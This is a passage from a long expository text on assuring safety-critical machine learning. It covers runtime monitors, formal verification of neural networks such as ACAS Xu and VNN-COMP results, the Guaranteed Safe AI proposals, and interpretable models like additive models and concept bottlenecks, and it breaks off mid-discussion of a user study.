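An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second needs 30 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. The monitor must therefore act while at least 30 metres of clear taxiway remain. If it does, the aircraft will stop in time however badly the network steers up to that point. An engineer can check this rule almost as easily as the reactor's pressure limit.

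The monitor also needs a measure of how much clear taxiway remains. A map and satellite positioning could show where the pavement ends without machine learning, but they would not show a baggage cart left on the taxiway. Detecting the cart might require a second trained model, just as a self-driving car might need a second model to detect pedestrians and stop for them.

A monitor can check the model's inputs instead of its outputs. Cima and colleagues studied ways to detect images unlike those the model was meant to handle, because its performance estimates don't apply to them. Such a monitor might switch off a daylight traffic detector at dusk, but it wouldn't notice the detector missing a glider in an ordinary daytime image. Checking outputs wouldn't help either, because a missed glider produces no output. The pilot would then have to spot the glider, and may keep a weaker lookout if they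 have come to rely on the detector.

The method also fails if no safe backup exists. Stopping is a safe backup on a taxiway but not in the air. If the monitor detects a problem with a landing system, the aircraft can usually climb away and try again. But with little fuel left or a failed engine, climbing away may be more dangerous than continuing, so the monitor's intervention could cause an accident.

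Even a good monitor that can overrule the model may not make the model easier to certify, because EASA's 2024 guidance forbids lowering the assurance level of items within an AI component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a model does not qualify for a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system.

Backups will matter more if EASA approves Level 3 systems, because there may be no pilot to take over. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 discusses an independent oversight system that would act like a watchful person. For taxiing, that system might be little more than a map and the stopping-distance formula, but for landing it would also have to recognise other aircraft on the runway.

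## Mathematical proof about neural networks

None of the certification methods so far shows what a network will do on every input it could receive, but formal verification might. If engineers could prove that a network never gives a dangerous output, they might not need to know how it works inside.

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The task is to prove that

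f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

or to find a counterexample, an input for which this is false.

For the trip classifier, X could be every set of readings in which at least two of the four are clearly above 2,400, and Y would be "trip". ("Clearly" is there because a trained network's boundary will not fall exactly on the limit.) If the network averages the sensor readings, a verifier could find the stuck-sensor case even if nobody on the team had thought of it.

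### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units a and b, and one output y. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1 and that y must never exceed 1.5. We can't test infinitely many inputs, but we can use interval arithmetic to carry the whole range through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The proof fails because 2 is more than 1.5.

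The requirement is in fact true. The bound is loose because it allows a and b to equal 1 at the same time, but a is 1 only when x is 1, and b is 1 only when x is −1. Splitting the range at zero fixes this:

| Range of x | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

So y never exceeds 1, which is the exact answer, because this network computes the size of x without its sign.

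We can also prove that y ≤ 1 without splitting, by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. The most successful verifiers combine the two methods. They carry linear bounds through the layers and split into cases when the bounds are too loose.

Each unit is either on or off, so splitting n units could require 2ⁿ cases. For the trip classifier's 128 hidden units, that is about 3 × 10³⁸. Verifiers usually avoid most of these cases because the bounds often show that a unit stays on, or stays off, throughout the range.

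In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use the same two-unit network as an example and state that its output is always identical to its input. By their equations, this is true only when x is not negative. An attempt to prove the statement for the whole range would produce a counterexample such as x = −1, where y is 1.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The main test of the verifier Reluplex was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. The system originally took its advice from a large table rather than a neural network. Its designers made the table by describing encounters mathematically and calculating a score for each possible manoeuvre in millions of situations. The table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer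 and Owen, 2018). After the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it still held 600 million numbers and needed more than two gigabytes, whereas older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 megabytes.

Julian and his co-authors therefore trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table. When they trained it with an ordinary measure of error, its scores were accurate but often changed which manoeuvre ranked best, so it agreed with the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time. When they put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking, agreement rose to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out the jumps between the table's entries.

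The version that researchers usually verify has 45 networks. The system chooses one based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden units, five inputs and five outputs. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

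Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice in situations they didn't simulate. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties to prove. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they checked. Another property took about four and a half days of computing to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

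Two of the properties were false. One was that if the previous advice was a weak left turn and the aircraft were well separated vertically, the network would either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. This confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

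The other false property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The mistake was in the property, but a verifier reports that in the same way as a fault in the network, so somebody who understands the system has to tell the two apart.

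Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as solving any of a large family of puzzles for which no known method is always fast. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from such pieces can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. This result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier. With the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

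All ten properties concern a single run of a network. Avoiding a collision takes many runs, because the aircraft move and the system issues new advice every second. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole encounter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every near-collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to see whether any could have begun with the aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite.

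Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even so, they found encounters in which the original, unrounded networks let the aircraft collide. They could prove the rounded version safe only under stricter assumptions about the speed of the aircraft receiving the advice. So a system can fail at its main purpose even when the proofs about its individual outputs are correct, and something similar happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

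### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and researchers compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time, under a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

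These are some of the winner's results in 2026:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 in each network | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone remains stable within a given region | 80 of 80 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in an expected range, or moves in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
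| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformers in the competition are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 and have only two or three layers, yet the winner could not settle 77 of their problems. The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The transformer benchmark excludes images that were easy to verify, so the winner's success rate on ordinary images would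 be higher.

A more serious limitation is that most of the image properties cover very little. In the transformer problems, no pixel may change by more than 1/255 of its range. A proof shows that the network gives the same label to one particular photograph and every version of it within that limit. It doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't apply to other photographs. A team with a pedestrian detector could prove this for every image in its test set, and the proofs still wouldn't cover a new photograph of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat.

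The drone problems are closer to what an engineer needs because they include the drone's movement as well as the controller's output, which partly answers Bak and Tran's objection. But the benchmark represents the physics with a second small network, trained to approximate how a drone moves in two dimensions, so the proof is about that approximation.

Verifiers have bugs, like other software. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did this once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner, but almost none of those problems have known counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, whereas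 the computer that runs it rounds its results.

Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An outside reviewer could then check the system independently, without having to trust the verifier.

### Requirements that nobody can write as a formula

"Stay clear of the intruder" is easy to turn into mathematics. If ρ(t) is the horizontal distance between the aircraft at time t, the requirement is that

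ρ(t) ≥ 500 feet whenever the aircraft are at the same altitude

Nobody has an equivalent formula for "do not deceive the user". Such a formula would have to define mathematically what the user believes and when the system is responsible for a false belief. Checking that each sentence is true would not be enough, since a person can say only true things and still deceive by leaving something out, and a false statement in a story need not deceive anyone.

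One set of problems in the competition, safeNLP, shows how far researchers can get by substituting a narrower requirement. Part of it concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human. Its designers took sentences in which people ask whether they are talking to a machine and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model converted each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained each group of variations. The task was to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as this kind of question.

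The best verifiers settled all 1,080 safeNLP problems, including similar ones about medical questions, and found counterexamples in 662. Even a successful proof covers only the classifier, so the chatbot could still answer the question falsely. A new way of asking the question might also fall outside the box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample is not necessarily a question the classifier would get wrong in use.

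It may be possible to write formulas for other parts of honesty or harmlessness, and a proof about one part could still be valuable. For example, engineers could write a formula that is true only if a program never sends a file without a recorded approval. They would still have to argue that the parts together cover what they wanted.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The verifiers in the competition prove bounds on a network's outputs without anyone learning what its units do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use knowledge of a model's mechanism to reduce the computation a proof requires. They studied single-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

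An explanation of how a model works can shorten a proof about it. Suppose a model is meant to output the largest of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. The simplest proof runs the model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists. If a researcher finds that the model gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output, the proof might need only 2,080 small checks. Of these, 2,016 would confirm that the model gives more weight to the larger number in each possible pair, and 64 would confirm that it copies each number correctly.

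Real weights don't follow such an explanation exactly. Wherever the model departs from it, the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect, and these allowances accumulate, so the guaranteed accuracy can be well below the real accuracy. An incorrect explanation also weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. A reviewer can use the strength of the guarantee to judge how well the explanation fits the model, without trusting the person who proposed the explanation.

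Gross and colleagues found that more understanding produced shorter proofs, though they call this evidence preliminary. Their models lacked components that ordinary transformers have, and they could shorten the part of the proof about copying only slightly. The accumulating errors were a key obstacle, and Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging any account of a model's mechanism and cites two follow-up papers, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

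This work suggests that engineers may need to understand how a large network works before they can prove anything useful about it, because the number of cases to check grows so quickly with the network's size. With enough computing power, a verifier can often prove properties of a small network without that understanding.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proof to become a condition for using powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as the systems that already have to meet strict standards, and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. The proposal has three components:

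- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model

Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu was a small example of this arrangement. Their world model combined the equations of flight with the assumption that the intruder never turns. Their specification was the 500-foot limit, and they verified the system by searching backwards from collisions. Even if the search had found no collisions, the guarantee would not have covered an intruder that turned.

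The world model is the most doubtful part of the proposal. Engineers have good equations for aircraft and power grids, but nobody has a mathematical model of how millions of people will react to a chatbot's advice. Even good equations can leave something out. A flawless proof based on the B Reactor's design calculations, for example, would have missed the xenon.

Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme she directs, describes some ways to deal with this. The world model can represent its own uncertainty. The specification can cap the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, rather than rule out harm altogether. While the system runs, a monitor can check whether observations still fit the model. These measures would make a guarantee more realistic, but a monitor helps only if the first mismatch is mild enough to leave time to react.

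Another objection is that current verifiers can't handle the largest networks. One reply is to verify what the AI produces, such as a plan or a program, instead of the AI itself. Another is to train a network to supply a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. An example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy. If it provably falls at every step, the system must settle into a stable state. Such a certificate works for a controller with a clear physical goal, but not for a requirement that nobody can state.

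Dalrymple and colleagues think that AI with such guarantees could remain competitive with AI that lacks them. The British programme, which the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million, was meant to help demonstrate this. When it began in 2024, its leaders wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. The programme has since changed direction.

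Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. AI also advanced faster than the programme's leaders had expected, so they moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), one of them recalls expecting to select no teams for the training work, because general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct.

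The programme runs until the end of 2027. Most of its new work uses AI to guarantee other software, so it will be a less direct test of whether anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a powerful AI system. The change of direction does not show that the original proposal was wrong.

### Proofs and programs written by AI

The case for the new direction is that AI has made proofs much easier to produce. A small, separate program can check every step of a proof, so people don't need to trust the AI that wrote it. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that AI succeeded in writing verified code 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. He expected these figures to improve quickly. His group is also working to verify the messaging app Signal.

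AI can write verification tools too. Two researchers used the coding assistant Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. This record is impressive, but it is still a test result. Engineers could rely on Vibecheck with more confidence if it produced proofs that a simple checker could confirm.

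Tegmark argues that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. For jobs where engineers can write down the rule, an AI could instead write an ordinary program and prove that the program follows the rule. It could do this for the reactor trip, and the finished system would contain no neural network. Engineers could then read the program and check the proof to answer the five questions about as well as they can for a program written by a person, even if nobody understood the AI. Producing the proof along with the program could also avoid the slow retrospective analysis that Sizewell B needed.

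Making proofs easier to produce does not make the requirements more likely to be right. It would not have prevented the flight-software failures that Rushby attributed to wrong requirements. Ammann expects that as verification grows, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. Her programme includes developing ways to help them do this. An AI could draft the specification too, but somebody would still have to decide whether it expressed what the engineers wanted. The ACAS Xu researchers misjudged a property that takes one sentence to state, and a specification for a whole aircraft system would contain many properties.

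An AI that writes verified programs can't yet replace the networks that interpret camera images, because nobody can give it a formula that defines which images contain a pedestrian.

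## Experiments with small interpretable models

When nobody can write a rule in advance, engineers can have a program find one in the data and restrict it to rules that people can read. This works best on tables where each row is a case and each column has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Researchers have compared models built this way with less readable ones on medical, legal and financial records, and have tried to extend the approach to images.

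### Lists and scoring tables

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A rule list is a simple kind of tree in which each question either gives an answer or leads to the next question. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
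2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Older methods build a tree by picking the best question available at each step, and they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(fraction of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

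If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scoring table predicts risk by adding up points. One table for predicting arrest within three years of release has five lines, including one that adds a point for two or more prior arrests, one that adds a point for being 18 to 24 on release, and one that subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1%. Doctors have long made tables like this by hand, but an algorithm chose the lines and points in this one.

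*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares the Florida list with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, while the list needs only age, sex and the number of past offences. On the Florida data, the two have similar rates of true and false positives. The longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

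This comparison doesn't show that a short list can match the best machine learning, because COMPAS is not a machine-learned model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. She does cite studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

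Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Suppose someone builds a simpler model to explain a black box. If the simpler model always matched what the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. If it matches only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users can't tell which.

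An explanation can also match a model's outputs while computing them differently. The news organisation ProPublica built a model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could imitate its scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who considers the dilemma still unresolved. The dilemma is a strong argument against explanations meant to replace a whole model, but a weaker one against partial explanations. For example, OpenAI's account of the circuit that closes quotation marks can be correct and useful even though it cannot replace the model.

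Rudin also suspects that many problems have a model that is both simple and accurate, though she doesn't claim that all do. Limited data usually allows many different models to fit about equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data.

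In the reactor trip problem, when all four sensors agree in every training example, the rule "the first sensor is over the limit" fits the data as well as averaging or the two-out-of-four rule. An algorithm that prefers short rules would choose it, although it is the worst of the three, because one broken sensor could disable the trip. But any engineer who read this rule would reject it immediately, whereas the same engineer could not easily spot the averaging rule in the trip classifier's weights.

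Interpreting a model can also help improve its accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes. One of them, an additive model, won a prize.

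### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. To predict a probability p, it calculates

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The left side is called the log-odds. It is zero when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve fitted to one input. A curve can have almost any shape, but it can't depend on the other inputs. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps.

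In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used this method to predict which pneumonia patients would die. About 10% of patients did, which corresponds to a starting value of about −2.2. Here is the calculation for an 86-year-old with a very high fever, using approximate values from their curves and assuming that everything else about the patient contributes zero:

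| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| All other terms | 0 |
| Total | −0.85 |

The predicted risk of death is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.85) ≈ 30%

For a 40-year-old with no other risk factors, the age term is −0.27 and the predicted risk is about 8%. A doctor can see how much each fact about the patient contributed to the prediction and can disagree with any of them.

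### The asthma rule

Caruana had worked on the same problem in the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. Each score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

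The team was also testing a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the project, the doctors thought this was probably a real pattern in the data, even though they consider asthma a serious risk factor. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

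Accuracy tests missed the problem because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Asthmatics in the test set also tended to survive, so a model that rated them as low-risk scored better. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would have lost the care that was keeping them alive. Caruana (2022) notes in slides that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care, but not a doctor choosing a treatment.

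The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They abandoned the networks because they didn't know what similar patterns might be hidden in them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were. The project used logistic regression instead, which allowed someone to correct the asthma pattern by changing one number.

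The 2015 additive model largely removed the need to choose between accuracy and readability for this problem. Caruana and his colleagues trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable methods. It learned the asthma pattern again, and its curves also showed lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The strange shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

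To repair the model, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. If the term were −0.3 (an invented figure) and the 86-year-old had asthma, the model would predict a 24% risk, and deleting the term would raise the prediction to 30%. The other terms don't change, so the expert knows exactly what the edit has done. But the data can't show how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic who stays at home, so the expert has to use medical judgement to decide the size of the correction. Related terms, such as the one for chronic lung disease, may also reflect part of the same pattern.

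Additive models become harder to read as they grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues used a model with nearly 4,000 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable method. The researchers could rank the terms that mattered most for a particular patient, but nobody would check every term as carefully as an engineer checks the sixteen cases of the reactor trip.

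### How much accuracy readable models lose

On tabular data, simple interpretable models lose anywhere from almost no performance to a lot. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets, using a score where 1 is perfect. On two datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.015 of XGBoost, a leading method that combines many trees and is hard to interpret. On the dataset with the largest gap, XGBoost scored 0.638 and the decision tree 0.448.

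The paper's own model closed most of that gap, scoring 0.634 on the worst dataset. The paper classes this neural network as fully interpretable because it breaks its internal signals into simpler features. People still have to work out what those features mean, whereas the columns of a scoring table already have meanings.

*XNNTab* does not include additive models in this comparison. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines, a modern form of the model Caruana used, are competitive with XGBoost on standard benchmarks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but finds that they lose accuracy when the answer depends on a combination of many inputs. For example, a model that adds up separate curves can't represent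 the risk of a drug that is dangerous only for older patients with kidney disease who also take a second drug.

There is also no single best kind of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a short formula were best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two categories, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would work. Methods that searched for especially compact models also took much longer to train. Engineers who want a readable model may therefore have to try several kinds, and a good one may still exist even if the first fails.

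Critics of Rudin's position focus on cases where interpretable models do perform worse. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of understandable models in medicine, describes two hypothetical models for predicting cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements and detects 75% of cases, while the other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully follow and detects 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the second would warn doctors of 100 more cases. The paper argues that such gaps often arise because too little effort went into the understandable model. The benchmarks suggest that this is often, but not always, true for tabular data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* goes further, arguing that many real problems are beyond any intrinsically explainable method.

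*No silver bullet* makes a different objection, that even a decision tree can mislead its readers. Suppose a tree for armed ground spoilers first checks whether there is weight on the wheels and, if not, whether the wheels are spinning. It raises the spoilers if either is true. For an aircraft with spinning wheels and no weight on them, the path through the tree is "no weight on the wheels, wheels spinning, raise the spoilers". A reader might think the lack of weight was part of the reason, though it made no difference. In larger trees, most of the conditions on a path can be irrelevant. But a program can find the relevant ones quickly and exactly, which is much harder for a large neural network.

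### Concept bottlenecks

None of these methods works directly on photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In a concept bottleneck, one network converts the image into scores for named concepts, such as "bone spur", and a second, usually much simpler, model uses only those scores to reach the answer.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on two tasks. In one, models graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had already scored. In the other, models identified 200 species of bird using 112 features, such as wing colour. They compared bottlenecks whose two parts they had trained separately or together with an ordinary network:

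| Model | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it did on the birds. It also let people correct the model. When the researchers replaced two of the model's concept scores with the radiologists' own, the typical error in the x-ray grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In another test, they trained the models on images with each bird species pasted onto one kind of background, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck with both parts trained together misidentified 48%, probably because it relied less on the backgrounds.

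However, a bottleneck makes only the second half of the process readable. A radiologist can see that the model found a bone spur and how this affected the grade, but the network that found it is as opaque as any other. The method also needs people to label the concepts in the training images.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept score can also contain information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the true value predicted the grade with a typical error of 0.80. A bottleneck with that single concept, trained together with the rest of the model, had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten, so its score must have contained much more information than the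 concept itself.

Training the two parts one after the other doesn't necessarily prevent this. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to tell from those scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores could fall anywhere between yes and no, so a digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher "is a 4" score than one that doesn't. The second network had learned to use those small differences.

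A standard measure of leakage, from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), compares a concept's score ĉ with its true value c:

leakage = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is how much knowing the score or the true value reduces that uncertainty. Researchers count negative results as zero. If knowing whether a bone spur is present removes 20% of the uncertainty about the arthritis grade but knowing the model's "bone spur" score removes 30%, the leakage is 0.1.

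*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and about twice that for two newer designs. A fourth design scored only 0.002, because it predicted the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore shows little unless someone also checks that the model uses its concepts.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly reduce performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. It often improves performance, much as the asthma rule improved test scores. But it misleads users about why the model reached its answer, and it can cause corrections to the concepts to make the answer worse. In one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, which put little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing the concept scores with the true values made the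 grades slightly less accurate.

Designers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to yes or no, or by training the second part only on the true concept values. Both can lower accuracy. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that models with graded scores leaked more, while those with yes-or-no concepts often performed worse and were harder to train. They also found that models could identify concepts accurately while relying on the wrong parts of the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall substantially when designers remove every route around the concepts. Some designs, including concept layers for language models, deliberately keep such a route.

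The trade-off may not be permanent. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the answer. A model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way, a problem called leakage. In the paper's tests, one existing design leaked strongly and the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage. Independent reviewers could run the same test on other models to get some evidence of whether the concepts match their labels.

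### Whether transparency helps people catch mistakes

Even if a model is readable, the people who use it may not notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and almost identical predictions, so any difference between the groups' responses came from how the researchers presented the model.

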